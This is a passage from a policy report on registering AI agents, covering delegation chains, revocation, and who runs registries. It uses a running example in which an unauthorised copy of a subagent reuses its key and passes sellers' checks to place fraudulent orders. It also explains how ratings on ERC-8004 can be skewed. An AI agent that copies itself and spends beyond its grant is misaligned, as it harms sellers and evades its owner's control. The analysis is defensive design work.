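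This puts victims at a disadvantage. A seller with an unpaid order can't get the owner's name from the agent, another business or either agency, and has to persuade an authority to start a trace. He and his colleagues defend this by arguing that any private route to the name would also help the companies the system is supposed to protect people from. They add that a reader who finds this answer insufficient should reject the model, and for small debts it does look insufficient.

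They also write that a person who never registers an agent is not responsible for it. That may describe what the system can trace, but it would be a poor rule of liability because it would reward owners for not registering their agents.

According to He and colleagues, the system was built and under internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. No public report of a launch had turned up by early December, though the system may have started without an announcement. Another Chinese scheme has begun. In July 2026, Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported, citing state television, that officials had published seven national guidance standards for connecting agents and issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes. The report doesn't mention the split between the two agencies, so the codes are not evidence that the system He and colleagues describe is running.

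### The surveillance objection

A state that can order both agencies to comply can identify anyone. He and colleagues say so repeatedly, and confirm that Chinese authorities can lawfully do it. No technical barrier stops an improper request, because the agencies are separated only by rules and organisation charts. Neither agency tells a person that they have been traced. The State Information Center can also see all of one person's agents under one reference number, and can cut them off at the request of authorised government agencies. It is still unsettled which agencies those are and how a person could appeal.

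He and colleagues combine these points into the harshest reading of their own system, that it is "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that registration is voluntary under present law, and that businesses never receive the name, which matters to someone whose main worry is commercial exploitation. They add that a trace requires a separate demand to each of two agencies, which can both log their part, so mass identification should at least leave records.

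Voluntary registration means little once enough shops and banks require the credential, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The reply about businesses is strong, but the one about records is weaker than it first appears. He and colleagues write at one point that their model makes the tracing path auditable, but they withdraw that claim in their detailed account of the logs, because no oversight body can currently combine the two logs and reconstruct a complete trace. An inspector who could do that could also identify people.

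He and colleagues consider their design acceptable only where courts credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing, and where people have more to fear from companies than from the state. They decline to say whether China meets these conditions, calling it a legal question outside their expertise. Given who employs them, it is hard to see how they could have published a negative answer. Readers can still take the technical description seriously, but the most important question about the system remains open.

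Registries elsewhere face a similar objection. If a private registry like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose keeps the pseudonyms and names together, a single court order or break-in is enough to connect them. Its advantage would have to come from the courts that issue the orders and from the registry's willingness to contest bad ones.

A stronger technical safeguard is to encrypt the names in the registry and divide the decryption key among *n* holders, so that any *k* of them can recover it together while *k* − 1 of them learn nothing. With five holders and a threshold of three, an official would need three separate organisations to cooperate, and lawful traces would still be possible if two holders lost their shares. He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse than their own design, but object that it is difficult to manage on a national scale and that the state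 would in practice appoint the holders anyway. Whether the second objection holds depends on the government. A court, a data protection authority and a civil liberties group could each hold a share, though every additional independent holder makes an urgent trace slower.

It also helps to collect less. A registry needs a record of who owns an agent, but not of where the agent shops. Sellers reveal this if they have to contact the registry every time they check a number, but not if they can check the registry's signature on a credential themselves. Private people's agents could carry such a credential with the owner's name sealed, while a company that sends agents out to spend money would show its name openly. This design would identify the import company to its suppliers, which already know it from the invoices, without identifying the person with the clinic appointment.

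### Paid stand-ins and shell companies

All of these designs depend on the verified person being the agent's real owner. A fraudster can pay, threaten or trick somebody else into passing the face check. Because the document and the face are both genuine, a trace can work correctly and still lead to a person who knows almost nothing about the agent. He and colleagues expect this to happen, since real-name registration systems have repeatedly produced markets in verified accounts.

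Their own design makes stand-ins cheaper, because it verifies a person once and then lets them add any number of agents. If a stand-in takes $500 to pass the check and then registers 100 agents, each agent costs $5. If the registry repeated the face check for every agent and the stand-in wanted another $20 each time, the cost would rise to $25 per agent, which is still tiny compared with the $900,000 in orders that a single agent can run up. The face check that Lin and colleagues want when an agent starts work would also make a stand-in more expensive, but the registry would still name the stand-in instead of the real owner.

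A registry has a better chance of catching stand-ins if it looks for odd patterns, such as a student with 100 purchasing agents, or 30 people who all registered from one address on the same day. It could also limit how many agents a person may add before someone reviews the registrations. But it can only do this if it can see which agents belong to the same person, and that ability is what worries people about the State Information Center. Giving every agent a separate, unlinkable reference would be more private but would make stand-ins much harder to find.

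Companies also make good stand-ins because, unlike a person, a company can't decide to back out. Company registers have long accepted shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business, without finding out who was behind them.

For most of its history, Companies House, which registers British companies, accepted the names on applications without checking them. In 2013 a businessman named Kevin Brewer demonstrated this by forming a company with Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for Companies House, as a director without Cable's knowledge. A court convicted Brewer in 2018 of filing false information. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors only on 18 November 2025, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Existing directors got a one-year transition period. The checks also apply to "people with significant control", typically those with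 more than a quarter of the shares or votes.

Such a check would probably have stopped Brewer, who didn't have Cable's passport or face. It does much less against a real director who has his own passport and takes £200 to sign whatever arrives in the post. Companies House would then have verified the name of someone who doesn't control the company.

The United States has moved in the other direction. Most states let people form companies without saying who owns them. Congress tried to change this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report the people who own or control them to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. The reports were meant for the authorities and some banks, not the public. Companies began filing in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies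 that register to do business there. An agent register that accepted an American company based on its state registration could therefore give the police a company name and a mailbox, with no federal list of owners to check.

New kinds of company may make this worse. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's congress is considering a bill for companies that humans own but only agents operate, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. They warn that owners could use legal personhood for agents to escape liability. Such a company would look like a valid owner in a register, but a seller who wrote to it would get a reply from another agent.

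A registry should therefore record separately whether a company exists and who controls it, along with how it checked each fact. For the import company, it would record the company's name and number, a director who has passed an identity check, and the people who own or control the company. Sellers would see the name and number, and the police could get the rest. The registry could also mark an entry as unverified if it has found no evidence of who controls the company. Some honest companies would carry that mark for a while, particularly those from places with no official list of owners, but sellers could still deal with them by asking for payment in advance.

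## Recording copies and subagents

The register now names the import company and its purchasing agent. The 12 subagents and the copy started later, and nobody filled in a form for them. The register can still connect them to the company if every agent that passes authority to another leaves a signed record of it.

### What one agent passes to another

A *delegation* is a signed record of who grants authority, who receives it, what the recipient may do, and from when to when. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, write it as five items,

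(*u*, *a*, *p*, *t*₁, *t*₂),

meaning that owner *u* allows agent *a* to do *p* between times *t*₁ and *t*₂. In their example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 during a fixed period. She signs this as a credential that names the agent.

Ramil and colleagues list an agent's owner separately from the permissions granted to it. An agent may act only if the person who granted the permission owns the agent, the permission covers the action, the action falls within the permitted period, and nobody has cancelled the grant. When the period ends, the agent loses its permission but still has the same owner. A register needs this separation because somebody has to answer for an agent that keeps acting after its permission has ended.

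Their definition covers a single step, from a human to an agent. An agent that starts a subagent can write the same kind of record and sign it with its own key. The grants that lead from the company through its agent to a subagent form a *delegation chain*.

Two rules make a chain safe. A subagent never receives more than its parent holds, and its authority never outlasts its parent's. If grant number *i* allows the set of actions *P*ᵢ from time *s*ᵢ to time *e*ᵢ, the next grant has to satisfy

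*P*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ ≤ *s*ᵢ₊₁ < *e*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *e*ᵢ.

The new set of actions contains only actions from the old set, and the new period lies inside the old one. Since this holds at every step, no agent at the bottom of the tree can have a permission that the company didn't grant at the top.

The rules have a gap for permissions that agents use up, such as money. Suppose the company lets its agent spend $48,000, and the agent gives each of 12 subagents the same limit. No subagent has a higher limit than its parent, but together they can spend $576,000. To prevent this, the agent has to divide the budget into $4,000 shares, or somebody has to keep a running total. A limit of $4,000 per order has the same gap if the number of orders is unlimited. The copy's $900,000 could be 300 orders averaging $3,000, each within the limit.

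### Checking a chain

An order from the seventh subagent would arrive with two grants attached, one from the company to its agent and one from the agent to the subagent. The seller's software would start at the top:

1. Find the company in the register, get its public key, and check its signature on the first grant.
2. Check that the recipient of the first grant signed the second one, using the key that the first grant names.
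3. Compare the permissions. Those in the second grant must fit inside those in the first.
4. Compare the dates, and check that the current time falls within both periods.
5. Check that nobody has cancelled either grant.
6. Check that the subagent signed this order with the key in the last grant, that its permission covers the order, and that the order names this seller and carries a number the seller hasn't seen before.

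The order number stops anyone who intercepts a valid order from reusing it. With a longer chain, the software repeats steps 2 to 5 for each further grant.

The seller has to refuse the order if any step fails or the software cannot complete it. This applies when a permission uses terms the software doesn't recognise, when the parent had marked a grant as not to be passed on, and when a grant is missing, even if the signature at the end of the chain is valid.

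Step 3 is the hardest to automate. A program can easily compare $4,000 with $48,000, but it can tell that "printer paper" falls under "office supplies" only if both sides use the same list of categories. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online sign-in standards, suggests using AI to translate a user's plain instructions into machine-readable limits. The user would approve the instructions and the software would enforce the limits. A mistake in the translation would still pass down the whole chain.

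South describes two ways to narrow a permission when an agent passes it to a subagent. In the first, the agent asks a central server for a weaker token to give to the subagent. OAuth, the protocol that lets an app read someone's calendar without their password, already has a standard for this exchange. The server can enforce both rules and refuse further requests once someone has cancelled the agent's authority. But the agent has to wait for the server each time it starts a subagent.

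The alternative is a token that its holder can weaken without contacting anyone. One such format is called a macaroon. The holder adds a restriction *r*, such as "only orders under $4,000", and replaces the old signature *t* with

*t*′ = *H*(*t*, *r*),

where *H* is a function that nobody can run backwards. The subagent receives *t*′ and cannot recover *t*, so it can add further restrictions but can't remove this one. The service that issued the original token can repeat the calculation and check the result. This takes care of the narrowing, but whoever has the token can use it, much like cash. A register of owners needs more than that, so the token should also name the recipient's key and be worthless without a signature from it.

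Sellers can't yet count on receiving a delegation chain they can check. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no way to link several, and that no standard for verifying longer chains is in use. A draft submitted to the IETF, *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), adds that when systems pass authority along several steps, often only the issuer's policy stops a later step from carrying more authority than an earlier one. A seller at another company has to take that policy on trust.

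### Why sharing a password destroys the record

The quickest way for an agent to give a subagent access is to share its own password or token. A seller then sees the parent agent's name on every order, whichever subagent placed it. Many organisations already run all their agents on shared keys.

The same problem arises one level up when an agent logs in as its user, as at Estonia's tax board. South recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. Earlier in 2025, he and other researchers had proposed a scheme called authenticated delegation. They describe it as an extension of OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related sign-in standard, that adds agent-specific credentials and verifiable delegation chains.

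Sharing a password also breaks both rules. A subagent that only needs to order tape could change the delivery address, because its parent could. Its access ends only when somebody changes the password, which may be weeks after the job is done. Changing the password to stop the seventh subagent also stops the other 11 and the purchasing agent. Every holder can pass the password on, and the company has no list of who has it.

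### Where the copy's chain breaks

Suppose the purchasing agent does things properly and gives each subagent its own key and its own grant. The tree would look like this:

```
Import company
└── Purchasing agent      orders up to $4,000 each, Monday to Friday
    ├── Subagents 1–6     orders up to $4,000 each, Monday to Thursday
    ├── Subagent 7        orders up to $4,000 each, Monday to Thursday
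    │   └─✗─ Copy         NO GRANT: the chain breaks here
    └── Subagents 8–12    orders up to $4,000 each, Monday to Thursday
```

Nobody signed a grant to the copy, so if the copy generated its own key and used that key to sign an order, a seller would find no grant for the key and refuse the order.

But the copy also has the seventh subagent's key, since it started with the same files. It can attach the subagent's two grants and sign as the subagent. The order will then pass all six checks, so the seller has no way to see that the chain is broken.

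The grants' end dates still help, because they take effect without anyone sending a message. The seventh subagent's grant will have expired by Friday, so every seller who checks it then will refuse the copy as well. The danger is greater if the company wants to stop the subagent on Tuesday, because the sellers then have to find out about that decision.

### Numbering the offspring

A register can treat a subagent's number in three ways.

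| Method | Work for each new subagent | How far a trace gets | What sellers can connect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The subagent uses its parent's number | None | To the parent and its subagents as a group | All the group's orders |
| The registry issues a new number that points to the parent | One request to the registry | To the individual subagent | Orders from the same family, if sellers can see the pointer |
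| The register lists only the parent, and logs cover the rest | One log entry | To the parent, then as far as the logs go | Orders that show the parent's number |

In the Chinese system, subagents that share their parent's key also use its number, while an agent with its own copy of the system's connection software needs its own registration. He and colleagues list the sharing among the system's limitations, because a subagent's signature looks the same as its parent's and an action can be traced only to the group. Sharing takes little work and is probably good enough for a person with one assistant. At the import company, though, nobody would be able to tell the seventh subagent's orders from the others' or cut off that subagent alone.

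Issuing a new number for every subagent makes tracing more precise, but it takes too long for the shortest-lived agents. A round trip to a distant server often takes tens of milliseconds, so an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds could finish before its number arrived. One process that ran such agents back to back would also need 4.3 million numbers a day.

A parent can avoid the wait by having the subagent create its own number. The subagent generates a key pair, which usually takes less than a millisecond, and uses a fingerprint of the public key as its number. The parent then signs a grant to that key. If the subagent places an order, the seller receives the number as part of the chain. If it only compares two prices and stops, the number can stay in the company's log. Ramil and colleagues similarly derive their identifiers from public keys, but they also record them on a blockchain.

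This seems the best arrangement for the purchasing agent, whose subagents would have their own keys and numbers but no entries in the register. A subagent that moves to another provider or runs for more than a day could be an exception, since people are more likely to lose track of it and it has time to wait for registration.

Chains create a privacy problem that the registry's numbers alone don't solve. If a private person's agent uses a different pseudonym at each shop but attaches the same first grant everywhere, two shops can match the grants and discover that they share a customer. To prevent this, the owner's software would have to prepare a separate first grant, with a separate key, for each shop. This takes little work, but it has to be part of the design from the start. The shape of the tree can also reveal information about a business. A supplier who learns that the company has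 started 12 subagents to find cardboard boxes may conclude that it needs boxes urgently and raise the price.

### The search for a common format

If subagents appear only in logs, someone later has to join the logs of several companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to do this in a draft submitted to the IETF, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The user's software, each agent and each outside service would write their own records. Every request would carry a shared identifier and a reference to the step before it, so that an auditor could put the records in order.

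In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had asked a booking agency's agent, which had asked an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

This would work well for a purchasing agent that follows the rules, but an unauthorised copy could leave out the shared identifier and start what looked like a new trail. The grants are therefore still necessary, because a seller can refuse an order that has no chain, while a gap in the logs is noticed only when somebody looks for it.

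It is unclear whether the proposal will become a standard. In July the IETF declined the organisers' request for a session on it called AUDIT, according to the history of Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF did schedule a session at its San Francisco meeting on 14–20 November. The agenda set aside 30 minutes for an open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible working group, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. No minutes had turned up by early December.

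The existing working group that maintains OAuth met jointly at the same conference with another, known as WIMSE, that works on identifying running software. According to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, they discussed whether the identifier that OAuth gives an application refers to the program or to one running instance of it. This has been vague for years, but it rarely mattered with human users. When an agent starts a subagent, the answer determines whether a service treats the two as one customer or as separate customers. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who gave it, and worries that the information exchanged to establish trust could let services track a person across sites.

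Several standards have been proposed. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two unrelated proposals both called AAuth. One has gone to the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. WIMSE has a third project, which combines existing standards. The OAuth group held a series of online meetings from September to reconsider some of the protocol's old assumptions, though Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that a draft's appearance at such a meeting doesn't mean the group has accepted it. Whoever builds a register now should probably store the five items of each grant in a plain form that can be converted later, rather than in any one of these formats.

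### Copies, forks, mergers and sales

A tree in which every agent has one parent and one owner is fairly easy to record. Software does not always keep that structure, and none of these proposals sets out rules for the cases below.

If an agent makes an exact copy of itself, both processes have the same private key, so checking their signatures can't tell them apart. A fingerprint of the model doesn't help either, because Ramil and colleagues expect agents from the same release to share one. They prove that an impostor has almost no chance of passing as a registered agent, but the proof assumes that the impostor doesn't have the agent's private key, and an exact copy has it.

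A server can sometimes detect the copy through credential renewal. At each renewal, the server issues a one-time code for the next renewal and cancels the previous code. The original and the copy start with the same code. Whichever renews first gets a new one, so when the other presents the used code, the server can detect that two processes share an identity. OAuth servers already use this method to detect stolen tokens. The server can't identify which process is the copy, so it has to cut off both. If the seventh subagent shut down after copying itself, only the copy would renew, and the server wouldn't detect it. Keeping the key in a security chip is a stronger safeguard when the agent can stay on one machine.

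An agent permitted to copy itself should have the copy generate a new key and obtain a grant before doing anything else. If the seventh subagent signs the grant, the copy is its child and has to stop when the subagent's authority ends. If the purchasing agent signs, the copy is the subagent's sibling and may continue after that authority ends. A company that wants neither can set a subagent's limit on issuing further grants to zero.

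A *fork* is a copy that somebody changes, for instance by giving it new instructions or a different model. The register should keep the link to the original permanently, because a fault in the original may also be in the fork. But the fork should not keep permissions it no longer needs. For example, if an agent that orders boxes is forked to negotiate leases, the fork should lose the authority to order boxes.

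Deciding how much a fork must change before it needs a new number is harder. Agents add to their memory constantly, so a register that treated every new note as a new agent would be useless. A workable rule would require a new number when the owner, instructions or permissions change, and a log entry when the model changes. Ramil and colleagues would look for undeclared model changes by comparing an agent's behaviour, such as its response times and refusal rate, with its norm. They accept that this method would miss a new model whose behaviour stays within the tolerances.

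A merger combines two agents into one process with both agents' memories. Suppose the purchasing agent merges with a freight company's agent, which is allowed to pay shipping bills from the freight company's account. If the merged agent kept all the permissions of both, it could order goods for the importer and pay with the freight company's money, which neither company agreed to.

The record should therefore keep two parents and two separate chains. The agent would name one company for each action and use only that company's chain. For joint actions, it would have only the permissions that both companies had granted, and only until the earlier end date. South notes that no widely used protocol supports agents that serve several people with different permissions, so the companies would have to build this themselves. They also couldn't completely undo the merge, because the agent might still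 remember the importer's prices after the importer cancelled its grant. Two separate agents that exchange messages would usually be better.

Unlike the seller of a car, the seller of an agent can keep a copy of it. If the import company sold its purchasing agent with all 12 subagents running, the buyer would get an agent whose grants still let it charge purchases to the import company. The import company would still have the agent's private key and could sign orders that looked like the buyer's.

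South mentions transfers of ownership only briefly, as something that organisations should automate. A safe transfer would probably go like this:

1. The import company cancels its grant to the agent, which also ends the authority of all 12 subagents.
2. Both companies sign a record of the sale with an exact time, and the registry changes the owner of record as of that time.
3. The buyer generates a new key for the agent and issues a new grant.
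4. The agent starts new subagents under the new grant.

Orders placed before the recorded time stay with the import company. Interrupting the old subagents may lose a few minutes of work, but if they kept running, every later order could lead to a dispute over whose it was. As with a car, the old owner should remain on the record until the registry has accepted the change. Otherwise a company could avoid paying a bill by claiming it had sold the agent the day before.

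### Cancelling a branch

*Revocation* means cancelling a grant before its end date. Because a seller checks every grant in a chain, the company can stop a whole branch by cancelling the grant at the top. One entry on a cancellation list stops the seventh subagent and anything else that uses its grant, including a copy the company doesn't know about. The company would miss that copy if it had to cancel numbers one by one.

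The sellers still need to learn about the entry. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem, especially for tokens that agents can weaken and pass on without contacting a server, because there is no clear way to notify everyone down the chain immediately. Checking the registry for every order is the fastest way for a seller to find out, but it reveals to the registry where the agent shops. When the registry is offline, the seller must either refuse orders or risk accepting one from a revoked agent. In the Chinese system, revocation takes effect the next time a service checks the agent's credential, so a service that doesn't ask for credentials will keep accepting the agent.

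Another method is to issue credentials that expire quickly. The company's grant may run all week, but the agent also needs a short-lived credential confirming that the grant is still good, and it has to keep renewing it. After the company cancels the grant, the server refuses the next renewal. Sellers only have to look at the expiry time. The number of orders that can still get through is at most

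orders per minute × lifetime of the credential in minutes.

Suppose the copy places one order a minute, averaging $3,000, and the company cancels the seventh subagent's grant just after the copy renews its credential.

| Credential lifetime | Most orders after cancellation | Value of those orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 1,440 | $4,320,000 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | $30,000 |

If the cancellation came at a random moment between two renewals, the average would be half as many orders, which is 720 with 24-hour credentials and 5 with ten-minute ones. The sellers' $900,000 loss came from 300 orders, or five hours of ordering. With ten-minute credentials they would have lost at most $30,000, which the company could have paid out of its $60,000.

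With the shorter lifetime, each process has to renew 144 times a day instead of once, and a renewal server outage of more than ten minutes stops every agent that depends on it. These drawbacks are minor for an agent that buys packaging. Where a sudden stop could hurt someone, the company might accept a lifetime of an hour.

For large transactions, Ramil and colleagues suggest a compulsory wait between the request and its execution, longer than a cancellation takes to reach the whole system. Any cancellation sent before the wait began would then arrive before the transaction was executed. A seller could easily hold a $50,000 order for 15 minutes, but few customers would accept that delay for a small purchase such as a box of tape.

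Even after all of this, a copy that used its credential to open an account with a seller, and then logged in with a password, may be able to keep ordering through the account. South points to two standards that address this, one for sending security alerts between companies in near real time and one for telling a service to end a user's session. South also recommends deleting a compromised agent's identity completely, so that no forgotten permission remains. A register of owners should close the agent's entry instead of deleting it, because a seller may report an unpaid order months later.

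Short-lived credentials limit only the orders placed after the company acts. If the company took five hours to notice the copy, the copy would already have placed 300 orders, and ten-minute credentials would stop it at about 310. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. If the company's server allowed 20 orders before a person had to approve more, the copy could have spent at most about $60,000, which was all the company had. For this to work, someone has to count orders across all the sellers, and the subagent and its copy have to share the same limit of 20.

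## Running the register across providers and countries

So far this report has described the registry as an office that checks the import company, lists its purchasing agent and tells sellers when the company cancels a grant, without saying who runs it. The company's agents ran at three providers, which may be in three countries, so a seller may have to rely on a record kept by a foreign government or business.

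The job of running the register could go to a state agency, to the companies that sell AI and cloud services, or to competing registrars that follow common rules. The register could also sit on a public blockchain, where a program processes the entries and no single organisation is in charge.

### A state agency

States already keep the records that prove a person or company exists, so a state agency can check an owner's name more easily than anyone else. In the Chinese design, owners get an entry only after a check by the police ministry, for people, or against a national database of registered organisations, for companies. Owners run the agents on their own computers or cloud accounts. Each agent's address points to wherever the agent is running, so an agent can change provider and keep its address.

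According to He and colleagues, the State Information Center is technically able to block a person's agents by itself, and only procedure requires it to wait for a formal request from an authorised agency. They leave open whether a block would cancel existing credentials or just prevent new ones. If it cancelled existing ones, one mistaken request could stop the import company's purchasing at every service that checks them.

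A state register is also much less effective abroad. He et al. compare using a Chinese agent identity in Europe to travelling on a Chinese national ID card. A foreign seller may be able to check the signature, but has no agreed way to get the owner's name.

### Each provider for its own customers

A cloud or AI company knows who pays the bill, often sees a new instance start, and can shut it down. Microsoft sells businesses a register called Entra Agent ID, which lists their agents in the same directory as their employees' accounts. Each business's own administrators create and delete its entries.

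*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts Entra Agent ID among the tools that are getting better at identifying agents and managing them from creation to retirement. It argues that such tools can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it. It proposes an independent registry that ties every AI system to one or more legal persons.

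The more immediate problem for the import company is that its entries with one provider don't carry over to another. The two providers that host its 12 subagents would each keep a separate list, and the third provider might know only that a customer had rented a server. A seller with an unpaid order would have to work out which provider to ask. If the company moved its purchasing agent to another provider, it would need a new entry there, and complaints under the old number would lead to a closed account.

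Providers also earn money from the customers they would have to name or cut off. They are well placed to keep logs, but they make awkward public registrars. It would help if every provider recorded the same number for a given owner, issued by somebody else. The import company's number would then appear in every provider's records, as long as the third provider had asked for it. An account with no real owner can still get into a provider's register if the provider accepts a false name and a stolen card.

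### Competing registrars

A customer buys an internet domain name ending in .com from one of many registrars, while a single company, Verisign, keeps the master list. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, sets the rules. Customers who dislike their registrar can move to another and keep the name.

Drake applies this structure to agents. Registrars would check the hardware evidence, one registry operator would keep the central record, and a governance authority would accredit them all. An agent could change registrar by signing a request with its current key. The old registrar could refuse only if the agent had turned on an optional lock that the registrar must release before a transfer. An agent could therefore keep its number if its registrar went bankrupt. It could also keep its number when moving between cloud providers, provided it still had a key that the registry recognised.

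In April, Drake's draft allowed several registry operators and let an organisation run a register for its own agents. By October it allowed only one operator, because somebody could enrol the same chip on two separate lists. This gives the operator a lot of power. As a remedy, Drake proposes keeping an encrypted backup from which a successor could restore every number if the operator failed or lost its position.

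The governance authority doesn't exist yet, and the test registry that Drake runs can so far only create agent entries and check for duplicates. Its commands for other changes, including transfers between registrars, return an error, so the competition that justifies the design is still theoretical.

Drake gives nobody the power to delete an entry. A court could force the authority to drop a registrar, but this would affect every agent the registrar served, and each of them could move to another registrar. In the April draft, Drake called the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". But Drake lets each registrar decide whether to ask for an owner's contact details, whereas a birth certificate usually names a parent.

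Some groups would use the domain name system itself. The Agent Name Service, an open standard, relies on it and on the certificates that websites already use. The standard joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, on 10 November with the support of 11 organisations (Linux Foundation, 2026). A community group applied to ICANN on 12 August for a new domain ending, .agent (Nemethi, 2026). ICANN had not evaluated the application by the end of that month.

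CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out that the domain industry has a commercial interest in these plans. Drake raises the more practical objection that domain names expire and pass to new holders. Someone who bought the import company's lapsed name could present a new agent as the old one. A register that never reissues a number avoids this problem.

### A public blockchain

The best-known register without an operator is ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, which can also run programs. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August 2025, and the system went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, describes three registries: an identity registry that gives each agent a number, a reputation registry that stores ratings, and a validation registry meant to store the results of independent checks on an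 agent's work.

Registering an agent requires a wallet, an account that anyone with its secret key can control. The program assigns the next free number and records the wallet as the owner. It doesn't require a name or check whether the agent exists. The number stays the same when the agent changes provider, and the owner can sell it. Ratings are attached to the number, so a fraudster could buy one with good ratings.

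Nobody can delete the agent's number from the blockchain, but that is little evidence that the agent's description is true. The registry usually stores only the address of a file with the agent's name, purpose and contact points. If the file is on an ordinary web server, whoever runs the server can rewrite it without changing anything on the blockchain. *AI Agents*, from ENS, a service that provides readable names for blockchain accounts, lists this as an open problem, along with addresses that stop working.

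An owner can prevent unnoticed changes by putting the whole file on the blockchain, or by using a storage network where a file's address is computed from its contents. The owner can still replace the file, but doing so leaves a public record. Neither method ensures that the file is accurate, so a stranger could register an agent as "the import company's purchasing agent", and that false claim would also be permanent.

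Most early entries had no valid file listing a service. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no file address, and 446 bulk transactions had created nearly half of the entries. A valid file listing at least one service existed for 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, or roughly 12,000 agents (7%) in total.

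The ratings were worse. The reputation registry accepts almost any number as a score, and a reviewer doesn't need to have dealt with the agent. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *r*, one person can move the average to *t* by submitting the score

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nr*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Submitting a rating cost a median of under six cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

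Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as fake identities acting together. After they removed those reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left. The standard's designers expected other services to work out which reviewers are reliable, rather than have people decide whom to trust from a plain average. But no such service existed when Xiong and colleagues did the study, and they found no validation registry on the main networks either.

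Registration has since grown fast. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks, and ASPERN, which tracks automated activity on blockchains, showed about 2.36 million around 1 December. On 30 November, ASPERN tried to contact 2,088 of the computers that host these agents, and 279 replied successfully. The number of registrations is therefore a poor guide to the number of working agents.

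A seller who looked up the ERC-8004 number of the import company's copy would find a wallet. The wallet might be traceable to a person if its money had come through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. ERC-8004 doesn't itself establish who the owner is, but a register that checks names could publish its entries there.

### Why anyone would register

A law requiring owners to register their agents would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, because an unregistered agent can pass for an ordinary customer. The law could still be useful after an incident, since failure to register would be easier to prove than carelessness.

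The two national schemes don't rely on such a law, since registration is voluntary in China's and would be in Estonia's. China's seven standards for connecting agents are also only guidance, according to Sina News (2026, *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*). They cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). According to Cao (2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*), they are meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

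Few agents identify themselves now. China had issued only a little over 2,000 codes by July, and Forter's figures show that most orders placed by agents still go through shops' ordinary pages. ASPERN found 97,593 blockchain addresses that had made what it counts as agent payments, but could match only 916 of them, under 1%, to a named agent. Nearly two thirds of the addresses had made only one payment, so some may have been tests.

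The alternative to a legal duty to register is to require a registration number for something useful, such as buying from a shop. But a shop that requires one before its competitors do will lose orders.

A simple calculation shows how much risk a shop might accept instead. Suppose it makes a profit of *m* on each dollar of sales, and a share *p* of orders from unnumbered agents goes unpaid. On each dollar ordered, it can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*m* and lose *p*(1 − *m*), so it still comes out ahead as long as

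*p* < *m*.

With a 10% profit margin, the shop would turn away unnumbered agents only if more than one in ten of their orders went unpaid. It also has no reason to consider the losses these agents cause other shops.

Shops therefore need something milder than refusing unregistered agents outright. They could ask those agents to pay in advance and give registered ones 30 days to pay. The import company has only $60,000, so it would probably register to get the credit. A fraudster who wanted goods without paying would also have to register, or find a shop that gave credit to unregistered agents.

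The condition has to specify what kind of number counts. An ERC-8004 number costs very little and leads to a wallet, so a shop that accepted any number would learn almost nothing about who would pay. Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that organisations should admit only registered agents. That would protect the organisations but make registration compulsory in practice, including for people who can't easily prove who they are.

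A legal duty would probably work best on banks and payment firms, which are few and already check their customers. A law could require them to ask for an agent's registration number when a payment exceeds a certain amount. A private person's shopping assistant could stay unregistered if its payments were below that amount.

### Flags of convenience

Any register with rules gives someone a reason to open another with fewer. Shipping has dealt with this problem for a century. A merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and on the high seas that country is mainly responsible for enforcing safety and labour rules on board. International law calls for a "genuine link" between the ship and the country, but states have never agreed on what that requires.

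American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, partly to avoid American wages and labour rules. Liberia opened its register to foreign owners in 1948. Critics call such registers flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. Private companies based in the United States run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registers.

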